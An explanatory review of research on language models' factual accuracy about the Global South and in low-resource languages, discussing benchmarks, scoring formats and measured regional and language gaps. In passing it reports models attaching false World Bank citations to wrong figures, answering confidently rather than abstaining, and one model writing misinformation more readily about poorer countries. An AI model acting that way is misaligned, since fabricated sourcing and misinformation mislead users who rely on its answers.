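# How accurately language models answer questions about the Global South and in low-resource languages

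## What factual reliability means and why it can differ by place

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts such as drug doses or population figures. Factual reliability is how often the answers are true and how safely a user can act on them without checking. It varies with the subject, and also with the country a question is about and the language it is asked in, largely because of how models come to state facts.

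### How a model comes to state a fact

Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and after each round the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. If thousands of documents mention that Abuja is the capital of Nigeria, the model becomes more likely to predict "Abuja" after "the capital of Nigeria is", without anyone entering that fact directly. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from this training alone, without search or a supplied document.

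A language model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the source text up to the point where the answer appeared and had it complete the text. To test recall, they asked plain questions in different wordings and in both directions. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the fact was missing from the training text, though scarce text does make recall harder.

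Many chatbots no longer rely only on what they learned in training. They also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents from the web or a database when a question arrives and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval can greatly improve accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked commercial chatbots about same-day BBC News stories, which covered events too recent to be in the training text. The chatbots picked the right answer from five options 51–61% of the time with search off and 89–97% of the time with search on.

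However, retrieval works only if someone has published the page and a search engine has indexed it and ranked it high enough for the system to open it. If a hospital posts its timetable only on a notice board, a model cannot learn it from training or find it by searching.

### Four things an answer can be

Take an invented question: on which days does Tamberu District Hospital hold its antenatal clinic? Suppose the true answer is Tuesdays and Thursdays.

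| Outcome | What the answer would look like |
|---|---|
| Correct | Tuesdays and Thursdays. |
| Wrong | Mondays and Wednesdays. |
| Abstained | I do not have this hospital's clinic timetable. |
| True but too general to use | District hospitals usually hold antenatal clinics on fixed weekdays, so check before you travel. |

A woman who trusts the wrong answer loses a day and a bus fare. If the model declines to answer or gives only a general answer, she has to make a phone call. But the general answer hides that the model had nothing specific to offer, and a hurried grader might well mark it as true.

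Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or the model's sources do not support it. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, use the word more broadly, counting every response that fails to match the reference answer, including "I do not know." Yet when a model lacks a fact, abstaining is often the most useful response. Models also abstain less often than they should. *MSQA* (2026), a test of 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages, found that they often answer unfamiliar questions with high confidence.

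Chatbots that search the web can also make an error called source divergence, in which they accurately copy an answer from a document on the right topic, but the document gives a different fact from the one the user asked about. For example, a chatbot might find Tamberu's web page, cite it with a real link, and answer "Mondays and Wednesdays", which are the days of the immunisation clinic. Suzgun and colleagues saw this error with questions in Hindi, where chatbots used English-language pages whose details differed from those in the Hindi article. It may be the hardest error for a user to catch, since a glance at the source seems to confirm the answer.

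### The Global South and low-resource languages

The Global South is the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, but studies differ on which countries they include. UN Trade and Development, for example, counts all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, which puts wealthy Singapore in the South. A study that sorts countries by income would leave Singapore out. Two studies can report different "North–South gaps" just because they grouped the countries differently.

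"Low-resource language" is an even looser term. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviews 150 research papers that use it and finds no agreed meaning. Some papers point to poverty or politics, others to a shortage of linguists, software or data, and a few to speakers' limited say in what developers build. The papers also apply the label to languages with millions of speakers, such as Quechua. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on Nigerian languages, puts more than 90% of the world's 7,170 languages in the category. For factual questions, the useful meaning is just a language with little digital text to train models on, however many people speak it.

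Measuring that is awkward. According to *In Data or Invisible* (2026), only one scheme puts numbers on a language's digital coverage, and it does so by setting the quantity of annotated text collections against the number of Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia is a common ingredient of training text, and its article counts are at least public. In December 2026 they stood as follows:

| Language | Wikipedia articles | English articles for each one |
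|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 1 |
| Hausa | 122,404 | 59 |
| Igbo | 49,348 | 147 |
| Yorùbá | 41,392 | 176 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,742 | about 4,200 |

Roughly 30 million people speak Igbo, and about 120 million speak Nigerian Pidgin, including second-language speakers. Welsh has fewer than a million speakers but 284,942 articles, nearly six times as many as Igbo. How much is online in a language depends far more on schooling, money, internet access and the efforts of a few volunteers than on how many people speak it.

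Wikipedia article counts can overstate or understate how well models read a language, though. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has over six million articles because a computer program generated most of them. Nigerian Pidgin has very few, but it is a creole that grew out of English, so a model trained on English can understand much of it. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) argue in *NaijaFacts* that its article count understates how well models can read it.

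### The knowledge effect and the language effect

Poorly documented places and poorly documented languages often go together, but not always. A Brazilian can ask in Portuguese, a language with more than a million Wikipedia articles, about a small town that hardly anyone has written about. A Welsh speaker can ask in Welsh about the United Kingdom, one of the most written-about countries.

Afolabi and colleagues separate the two problems with a single question, "What was Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2023?" (The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at that year's birth rates.) A model can be asked the question in English and then in Yorùbá, and the correct figure is the same both times. The language effect is the drop in the model's accuracy from English to Yorùbá over many such questions.

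A model can be asked in English for the fertility rates of Nigeria and the United Kingdom, both of which official statisticians publish. The knowledge effect is the accuracy the model loses on the less documented country when the language stays the same. A Yorùbá speaker who asks about Nigeria in Yorùbá is exposed to both this effect and the effect of language.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More training in Yorùbá might shrink a language effect, but it would do little for a model that cannot produce the Nigerian figure in English either. That model needs to get the figure from better training text or from retrieval. The knowledge effect is only a measured difference in accuracy, so it does not by itself show whether the model's parameters lack the figure or hold it in a form the model cannot recall.

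### How tests score an answer, and why the format matters

In a multiple-choice test, the model sees a question with a few options and answers with a letter. Scoring takes little work and follows the same rule in every language. In a free-response test, the model writes its own answer, and a grader has to decide whether it is right.

Multiple-choice tests make models look more accurate than they are, for three reasons. First, guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test. Second, the options sometimes give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the options alone, with the questions hidden, and it scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. It scored 41% on a harder version with ten options, where guessing earns 10%. Third, picking out an answer is easier than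 producing it. The backwards questions that Calderon and colleagues asked, such as the one about the Boardwalk, were harder than forward questions for nearly every model in free response, but no harder in multiple choice. Scores on the news test were also inflated. Without search, the chatbots scored 51–61% on events that could not have been in their training data, where guessing would earn 20%.

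Removing the answer options lowers scores by an amount that depends on the task. When Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions with and without options, the best systems lost 11–13% and the average loss was 16–17%. The drop can be far larger on questions about local culture. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, put the same questions to models in both formats. GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, scored 87.0% on multiple choice, but only 2.3% of its open answers were fully correct. That drop reflects more than lost guessing, because the open version asked for an explanation in two to four sentences, which is more work than naming a fact, and human graders marked it on a sample of 59 questions. Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, also found a large gap between formats, with some smaller models scoring under 10%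 on open questions about African cultures.

The multiple-choice format can also make a difference between countries look smaller. Suppose a model knows 80% of a set of British facts and 20% of the matching Nigerian ones, and guesses the rest at random. With four options, it will score about 85% on Britain and 40% on Nigeria. Guessing therefore narrows the gap from 60 points to 45, even if the options give no clues to the answers.

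Free response avoids this but needs a grader. Datta and colleagues used the simplest kind, a text match that passes any answer containing the reference answer, so "Italian is the official language of Italy" passes for "Italian". When they checked the rule by hand, it was right in more than 95% of English cases but only "more than 88%" of cases in the other languages. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy in Hindi or Bengali could therefore come from grading errors.

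Most recent studies use an LLM judge, a language model that compares another model's free-text answer with a reference answer. The method depends on the reference. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with verified grades on hard mathematics problems, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A large model's agreement was 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it, and a tiny model's was 0.97 with the reference. Agreement between multiple-choice scores and the verified grades was 0.26. Judges do worse when the right answer is an explanation rather than a name or a number. In the Igbo study, they agreed with human graders about the quality of the language but not about whether the cultural content was accurate.

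The last choice is how to score answers that are neither right nor wrong. Suppose a model responds to 100 questions with 40 correct answers, 30 wrong ones, 20 abstentions and 10 answers too general to use. *NaijaFacts* instructs its judge to mark refusals as incorrect, so if the judge also rejects the general answers, the model scores 40%. Calderon and colleagues give their judge four labels and divide the correct answers by the total of correct and incorrect ones, which gives 40 out of 70, or 57%. In their tests, fewer than 5% of responses fell outside correct and incorrect, so the choice made little difference. It would matter a lot for a model that often abstains on questions about poorly documented places.

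### What each kind of evidence can answer

Asking the same question about different countries in one language measures the knowledge effect, and asking the same question in different languages measures the language effect. Only a test that varies both country and language can show which effect is larger and how the two interact. These tests mostly ask for short answers, so they don't detect vagueness well. Some researchers instead read long, open-ended answers and check whether they leave out relevant institutions or give generic advice.

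Researchers look for the cause of differences in accuracy by studying training data. They test it more directly with experiments that give models documents or extra training and measure whether accuracy rises. Audits of chatbots that search the web come closest to measuring what users receive, but their scores combine the effects of the search engine, the model and the product design. In health, expert graders can judge whether an error is dangerous, and clinic trials can show whether it changes what happens to patients. Court filings, news reports and surveys document harm from errors, but they cannot provide an error rate because nobody counts the correct answers.

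## Tests that ask the same question about different countries

The simplest way to measure the knowledge effect is to ask the same question and change only the country name. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) did this for nearly every country in the world. It tested 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4, the first Gemini and Llama 2. Its error rates are therefore old, and the differences between countries are more useful than the rates themselves.

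### Eleven statistics for about 200 countries

Each year the World Bank publishes the same development statistics for almost all countries. Moayeri and colleagues chose 11 of them, including population, unemployment, maternal mortality, access to electricity and the share of women in parliament. They asked every model for each figure in about 200 countries, a total of 2,225 questions per model. They told the models to reply with a number only and gave one worked example, for Switzerland. A program extracted a number from 88.9% of replies. The researchers left out the rest, including replies in which the model declined to answer.

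They compared each answer *a* with the World Bank's figure *b*, averaged over the latest three years:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Suppose a country's true maternal mortality rate is 500 deaths per 100,000 births and a model answers 400. The error is the difference divided by the larger number, or 100 / 500 = 0.2. An answer of 625 also gives 0.2, because 125 / 625 = 0.2. An answer ten times too high or too low gives 0.9, and no answer can score worse than 1, so a few wild guesses cannot dominate the average.

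The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. An answer with an error of 0.316 is off by a factor of about 1.5, and one with an error of 0.461 is off by a factor of about 1.9. The average error was 0.346 for countries the World Bank classes as high-income and 0.480 for those it classes as low-income. The 15 countries with the lowest error were all high-income and the 15 with the highest were all low-income, with the error nearly tripling from the lowest end of the ranking to the highest.

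The pattern held up in several checks. Of the models tested, 95% had their lowest error on high-income countries and 90% had their highest on low-income countries. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted countries into groups at random, the gaps between groups were far smaller. Asking for the value in 2016 or 2021 specifically made little difference. Using medians instead of means widened the gap, because the World Bank's "North America" is only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, and Bermuda raises its mean error.

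One check did change the size of the gap. The researchers reran the 15 open models with a different example country in the prompt:

| Example country | Error, North America | Error, Sub-Saharan Africa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.169 |
| Colombia | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.129 |
| Mali | 0.379 | 0.466 | 0.087 |

With Mali as the example, the gap was about half as large, and the worst region was the Middle East and North Africa (0.482) instead of Sub-Saharan Africa. A plausible reason is that a model with no firm figure for Chad gives an answer close to the number in the example, and Mali's number is closer to Chad's than Switzerland's is. Whatever the reason, part of the gap in the main results comes from using Switzerland as the example. Models were still more accurate about richer countries with all three examples.

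Some models added a source even though the prompt had asked for the number alone. The 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank had an average error of 0.465, no better than replies without a citation. The researchers had the World Bank's data, so they could tell that the attribution was usually false and made wrong numbers look verified to a user. One answer was off by almost exactly a factor of ten, and another matched the figure for the year after the one it cited.

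A country's error was only weakly related to its size. The correlation between error and population was −0.14, and between error and GDP −0.19, where −1 would mean that error falls in perfect step as the other number rises. Neither was statistically significant. Output per worker had the strongest correlation, at −0.40, but it still didn't predict error well. Moayeri and colleagues suspected that the amount of training text was behind the gap, but they noted that the World Bank's data covers all countries and is probably in the training text of many models. If so, publishing a figure once in a well-known place is not enough for a model to recall it.

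### Events, lists and opinion polls

Statistics are awkward to test because the model has to reproduce an exact number that changes every year. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests models on events instead. The researchers collected Wikipedia's pages on the notable events of each year in 22 countries, from 2015 to April 2025, plus a set for the world as a whole. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then wrote questions and answers from the news reports those pages link to. The researchers put the resulting 17,370 English questions to nine models. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with a human grader 88.5% of the time.

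In 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some of these gaps could have come from events after a model's training data ended, so Almeida and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the events before 2023. Nine countries still trailed by 20 points or more, and the largest gap was 40.

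The figures for individual countries are less reliable than the overall figure because some countries have few questions. The United Kingdom has 4,242, while Papua New Guinea has 59. Only 31 of the English questions about the Democratic Republic of Congo concern events before 2023, and an accuracy of 50% on 31 questions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Unlike the World Bank questions, these also differ from country to country, so some countries may have harder questions.

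Across countries, accuracy on the pre-2023 events rose strongly with GDP. The rank correlation, which compares the order of countries on two lists, was 0.73 for GDP and 0.15 for population. WorldBench had found almost no link with GDP. Different calculations probably explain part of the disagreement. Moayeri and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each model and statistic and averaged the results, which adds a lot of noise, while Almeida and colleagues averaged accuracy across models first. The kind of fact may matter too. The World Bank publishes population figures for both Malawi and Germany, but the number of reports about an election or a flood depends on how many newsrooms cover it.

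*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its 9,045 questions ask for lists of three to ten items drawn from Wikipedia tables, such as the films that won a particular award between two dates. The score rewards correct items and penalises missing and invented ones. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100. With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7. Regional differences persisted in these newer models, which did best on North and South American content and worst on African and Asian content, across model families and sizes.

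Its exact size is harder to determine, because the United States accounts for 77.9% of the questions. Only about 285 concern African countries, and 240 of those are about South Africa or Egypt. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has three. As with the events test, nobody matched the difficulty of the questions across regions.

Models also tend to do better for richer countries on tasks other than recalling facts. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compared models' predictions for each country with survey results. The predictions were closer in countries with higher GDP per person and more internet users, although these factors explained at most about a quarter of the variation between countries. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) filled the same prompt templates with names from every country and asked models to write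 misinformation. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often when the country ranked lower on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. This is a failure to refuse rather than a lack of knowledge, but it is another reason for readers in poorer countries to be cautious.

### How an average hides a regional gap

Developers usually report one overall score for a factual test, and a model can do badly on a whole continent without lowering that score much. About 3% of the questions in Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's test concern Africa. With that mix, a model that scored 40 on every other continent and 20 on Africa would have an overall score of 39.4. Doubling its African score would raise the total by 0.6 points, slightly more than the 0.4 points between Claude Opus 4.7 (35.0) and Claude Opus 4.6 (34.6) in the real results.

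SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, also has few questions about the Global South. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, went through all 4,326 questions and found 362, or 8.4%, that refer to it. A model that got all 362 wrong and the rest right would still score 91.6%.

The 8.4% figure overstates how well SimpleQA covers the Global South. Colombia accounts for 128 of the 362 questions, and 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced these 117 to a single contributor. Without Colombia, 234 questions remain, or 5.41% of the test. If someone published a separate "Global South" score for SimpleQA, nearly a third of it would depend on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

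These counts are approximate. The audit also sorts the questions into Global North, Global South without Colombia, and no location. These three groups add up to all 4,326 questions even though the Colombian ones should be missing, so some of those must have been counted in another group. The researchers counted questions without running any models on them, so the audit shows how little SimpleQA could reveal about a regional gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap on those questions is.

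WorldBench asks about the same 11 statistics for every country, so Chad counts as much as the United States. A test with more questions about some regions than others can address the imbalance by publishing each region's score and the number of questions behind it.

### A study in which the gap ran the other way

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, June 2026) reported the opposite pattern. Hung asked four models about 18 statistics on artificial intelligence, such as the number of AI research papers, patents and laws in a given country and year. Open-weight models are ones whose parameters anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat the test on exactly the same model. The questions covered about 2,990 combinations of country, statistic and year from 2010 to 2023. Hung worded each question three ways, for 35,880 answers in total.

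An answer was accurate if it fell within 10% of the recorded value. Any other figure was a "confident fabrication", a harsh name for an answer that might be 11% off. By this rule, 27.4% of answers were accurate and 71.8% were fabrications. All four models did better on the Global South:

| Model | Accurate, Global North | Accurate, Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.1% | 37.2% |
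| Qwen3-235B | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 15.9% |

The models were most accurate on questions about Africa, at 35.1%, compared with 24.4% for Europe. After adjusting for the model, the year and the theme of the question, the odds of a fabrication were about half as high for Africa as for Europe. The result deserves to be taken seriously because the test fixes faults in earlier work, in particular by asking only about years that the models' training data covers.

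Hung does not conclude that models know more about Africa. One of the two explanations Hung offers is that a proportional threshold is easier to meet for countries with small numbers. In the paper's example, a model passes if it answers 40 papers when the correct number is 44, but fails if it answers 12,000 for the United States when the correct number is 15,000.

That example does not work, because it compares a 9% miss with a 20% miss. A 9% miss on the American figure would be about 13,600, which also passes. A 20% miss on the small country would be 35, which fails. A percentage rule treats large and small values alike until the numbers get very small, and then it becomes stricter:

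| True count | Whole-number answers that pass |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 13,500 to 16,500 |
| 44 | 40 to 48 |
| 4 | 4 only |
| 0 | 0 only |

But small values are also easier to guess. One of the 18 statistics is the number of AI-related bills that a country enacted in 2023, with data for 124 countries. Few countries passed any, so most of the correct answers are presumably zero, and a model that has seen nothing about AI legislation in Chad can answer "zero" and very likely be right. Another statistic records whether a country had published a national AI strategy, which a random guess would get right half the time. Guessing therefore inflates the score on the "Regulation" theme, which consists of these two statistics and had the highest accuracy of any theme, at 42.2%.

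The other explanation is that some of the statistics don't exist for every country. Two of them are the computing power used to train a country's AI models and the number of parameters in those models. They exist for only 22 and 25 countries, mostly rich ones, and the tested models got just 1.8% of them right. Several others come from the OECD, whose members are mainly wealthy countries, and leave out nearly all of the Global South. The models were therefore asked different sets of questions about the two groups of countries.

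Suppose, for example, that a model knows all countries equally well and gets 40% of ordinary questions right but only 2% of those on computing power. If computing power makes up 25% of the questions about the North and 5% of those about the South, the model scores 30.5% on the North and 38.1% on the South. The adjustment for theme should remove some of this effect, but the themes are broad. The "Adoption" theme, for instance, mixes a World Bank index that covers 198 countries with a business survey that covers 34.

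Guessing and uneven data explain the reversal better than the threshold does. WorldBench also measured error in proportion to the value and still found the usual gap, so proportional scoring alone can't produce the reversal. Unlike the June test, WorldBench had the same set of statistics for nearly every country. A fair check of the June result would keep only the statistics that exist for both rich and poor countries, and drop the yes-or-no items and the zeros.

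The format of a question can change which countries a model does best on, even when the subject stays the same. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested models on regional Spanish vocabulary with both yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Most models did not consistently do well on the same countries in both formats. In the June study, asking how a country compared with its regional average raised accuracy from 23.5% to 31.7%, a change nearly as large as the difference between North and South.

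An earlier audit by the same researcher is much weaker evidence, though its result runs in the expected direction. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (February 2026), Hung asked one small model, Llama-3 8B, for eight AI statistics in each of 213 countries, a total of 1,704 questions. The model gave a figure in only 11.4% of its answers, and Hung did not check any of those figures against the data. It declined to answer 44.0% of the time, and almost all the other replies were general remarks with no figure. The questions asked for 2025 values, which a model released in 2024 could not have known. Most of the 30 countries with the most refusals were in Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, but with eight questions per country, a single answer changes a country's rate by 12.5 points. Angola is on both the list of countries with the most refusals and the list with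 the most figures.

The two audits do show how much refusal rates differ between models. The four models in the June study refused less than 0.1% of the time, even though the question asked for a figure only if the model had one. Hung took this as a sign that large current models almost never admit ignorance, but results in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggest that this depends on the developer. On questions beyond a model's knowledge, 98–99% of the failures by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were wrong answers rather than refusals. The share was 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. One chatbot may therefore invent a number for a poorly documented country where another says it doesn't know.

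### Answers from memory, mostly in English

Nearly all of these tests measure what a model can recall without searching the web. One entry in WorldBench did have web search, and its accuracy gap between high-income and low-income countries almost disappeared. Many people now use chatbots that search, so a gap of 20 or 40 points on recall doesn't predict the gap they will see. The recall gap matters most for people who use a model without search, or whose questions no good web page answers.

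Testing in English causes a different problem, because a fact about Senegal may be well covered in French and hardly at all in English. A model that answers the English question wrongly might still answer correctly in French. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran make this point about their own results and decline to say how much of the gap comes from the region and how much from the language. Tests in English could also overstate a model's accuracy for local users, many of whom would ask in another language.

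Almeida and colleagues partly checked whether results in English carry over to other languages by having DeepSeek-V3 translate their questions into the main language of each of the 16 countries where that language is not English. Average accuracy changed by less than 3% in ten of the 16, but it fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). The correlation between accuracy and the Human Development Index rose from 0.55 in English to 0.75 in the local languages. The gap measured in English is therefore a fair guide for a Brazilian or a Turk, but it understates the difficulty for an Ethiopian who asks in Amharic.

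All of these tests also depend on published facts. The World Bank has statistics for almost every country, but these are national totals, which don't help someone asking about a local clinic or a district court. The events test has a narrower source, Wikipedia's yearly pages, which list so few events for most African countries that Almeida and colleagues could not have built a usable set of questions for many of them. Their African results come only from Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

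## Tests that ask the same question in different languages or as different users

Almeida and colleagues translated their questions about news events, which keeps the fact fixed and isolates the effect of language. A related design also keeps the language fixed and changes only who seems to be asking. Researchers put a short description of the user before an English question and check whether the answer gets worse when the description is of, for example, an Iranian with little schooling.

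Both designs avoid a problem with tests that compare countries, where one country's questions may be harder than another's. But comparisons between languages still depend on good translations, because a poor one can change the question.

### Facts that models recall in one language and miss in another

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked 14 open models which country a city, landmark, festival or well-known person belongs to. They paired each of 13 languages with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia, Nepali with Nepal and Swahili with Kenya. They describe the test as 10,000 facts, but it consists of about 800 questions, each asked in all 13 languages. Several models correctly said in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai, an artist, is from Saudi Arabia, but got it wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili. The failure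 in English is surprising because models are trained on far more English than Arabic.

To see how common this was, Aggarwal and colleagues compared questions in the language of the country concerned with questions in the other 12 languages. Every country and every language counts equally on both sides of that comparison. A country or a language that is hard in general therefore can't produce a difference. All 14 models made significantly more errors in the other languages. The four Llama models show how the gap changes with size:

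| Model (billions of parameters) | Errors, country's own language | Errors, other languages | Recall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (1) | 34.7% | 66.0% | 0.247 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 24.1% | 47.5% | 0.375 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3 (8) | 4.6% | 25.8% | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| Llama-3 (70) | 2.4% | 9.9% | 0.835 | 0.862 |

The two scores come from the two error rates. Call the error rate in the country's own language *a* and the rate in other languages *b*, both as fractions:

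recall score = 3/2 × (1 / (a + b + 1) − 1/3)

transfer score = 2 × (1 / (|a − b| + 1) − 1/2)

The recall score is 1 for a model that makes no errors and 0 for a model that gets every answer wrong. The transfer score depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, so a model that is wrong half the time in every language gets a 1. The transfer score means little on its own, and Aggarwal and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

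The gap was 31 points in the smallest Llama model and 7 points in the largest. However, the questions were easy, and the models date from early 2025 or before. A large model could still have a wide gap on harder facts.

Models may also do better in a country's own language partly by guessing. If a question in Nepali asks which country a Nepali town is in, a model that has never come across the town can answer correctly by naming the country where people speak that language. The same strategy fails in English, so the model appears to know the fact only in Nepali. Counting how often models answer "Nepal" to questions in Nepali about towns in other countries would show how much this matters.

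The questions about other countries give a cleaner measure of the language effect. Averaged over the 14 models, the error rate on these was 30% in English, Chinese, French and Japanese, 51% in Hindi, Russian, Arabic and Greek, and 54% in Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili and Thai. Aggarwal and colleagues call the last group low-resource, a label that fits Turkish and Ukrainian poorly. Models did better in Turkish and Swahili than in the rest of that group. The researchers attribute this to the Latin alphabet, which lets a model reuse what it learned from English. "Mumbai" is spelled the same in Swahili and English, but in Nepali the model has to recognise a different string of characters.

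They also tested whether models could use a fact placed in the prompt, as they must after a web search. In one prompt, they told the model that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. Mistral-7B replied that neither did, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. Several small models often failed this easy task, and Swahili and Turkish lost their advantage on it. Giving a weak model the right document may therefore not be enough to get a correct answer.

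### Biographies checked claim by claim

An earlier study looked at longer answers. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. They made the request in nine languages and scored each biography in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 translated the biography into English.
2. A small model, Mistral-7B, split it into short claims, each stating one thing.
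3. The system checked each claim against the person's English Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports.

On 44 biographies that people had already graded by hand, the automatic scores averaged 0.640 and the human ones 0.626. The scores for GPT-4 in five of the nine languages, with the average of all nine, were:

| Language of the biography | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe |
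|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Swahili | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.585 | 0.610 |
| Bengali | 0.579 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| Arabic | 0.493 | 0.559 | 0.485 | 0.522 |
| Chinese | 0.453 | 0.502 | 0.479 | 0.514 |
| Average of nine languages | 0.566 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.576 |

The Americas scored best in six of the nine languages, and Shafayat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favours Western subjects. The evidence for this is weak, because the averages for the four continents are within three points of each other, and in English the leaders of African and European countries scored the same. Most countries in the Americas are in Latin America and the Caribbean, so a high score there is little evidence that the model favours rich countries. Heads of state are among the best documented people in any country, which may be why the gap is much smaller than in the tests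 of statistics and news events.

Language affected scores more than continent did, but the ranking of languages did not match the amount of text online in each. GPT-4 scored as well in Swahili as in English and worst in Chinese and Korean. Part of the explanation is that the score measures the share of claims that are correct, not how many claims there are. Biographies in Bengali had a similar share of correct claims to those in English but contained far fewer claims. Shafayat and colleagues also point out that the score gives the same credit to "attended a renowned university" as to "attended MIT", so a vague biography can score as well as a detailed one.

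English Wikipedia is also an imperfect reference, because a true claim counts as an error if the article leaves it out. This probably happens more often with short articles. Shafayat and colleagues tried Wikipedias in other languages instead, but the scores differed more from human grades when the articles were shorter. For the well-known people they sampled from the Swahili Wikipedia, the Swahili articles averaged 866 words, compared with 5,003 for the English ones.

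These scores are now out of date. Within one generation of models, the Bengali score rose from 0.12 for GPT-3.5 to 0.58 for GPT-4. Scores also differed a lot between developers. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scored 0.70 in English and 0.36 in Bengali.

### Recent error rates in African and South Asian languages

UNESCO and University College London published a report on AI and climate information in November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference. Climate science is a good subject for measuring the language effect, because carbon dioxide warms the planet whichever country the user lives in. allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026) gives the average accuracy by language:

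| Language | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| Hindi and Bengali | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| Urdu | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 21.7% |

*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports results for 33 models, but only five of them took the test in 13 languages. Accuracy in Spanish, French and Portuguese was close to accuracy in English. Models gave wrong answers nearly twice as often in Swahili as in English, although they still answered more than three-quarters of the Swahili questions correctly. All 13 languages are widely spoken, so the results probably overstate how accurate the models are in smaller languages such as Igbo.

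Other recent figures for South Asian languages are much less reliable. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin. They concluded that the models hallucinate far more in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin. But they had the models continue everyday conversations, which rarely have a correct answer, and scored the replies by automatically comparing them with the original ones. Many of the replies they counted as hallucinations were off-topic. For example, when a speaker in a Hindi conversation asked how old someone's children were, GPT-3.5 offered to help answer the question.

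The scores are also inconsistent across measures and sets of conversations. On one set of Hindi conversations, GPT-4o scored 99.9 out of 100 on a test of factual consistency but 8.1 on a test of whether its reply meant the same as the original. GPT-3.5's Mandarin score on the second test was 80.5 on one set of conversations and 26.8 on the other. These results don't provide a usable error rate for Hindi or Farsi.

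### Recent error rates in European languages

Icelandic is a low-resource language from a rich country. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open models on questions about Wikipedia passages in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The models had the passage in front of them, and it contained the answer word for word. An error here means that a model added or changed something the passage did not support, so the test measures careful reading rather than parametric knowledge. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported word or part of a word:

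| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
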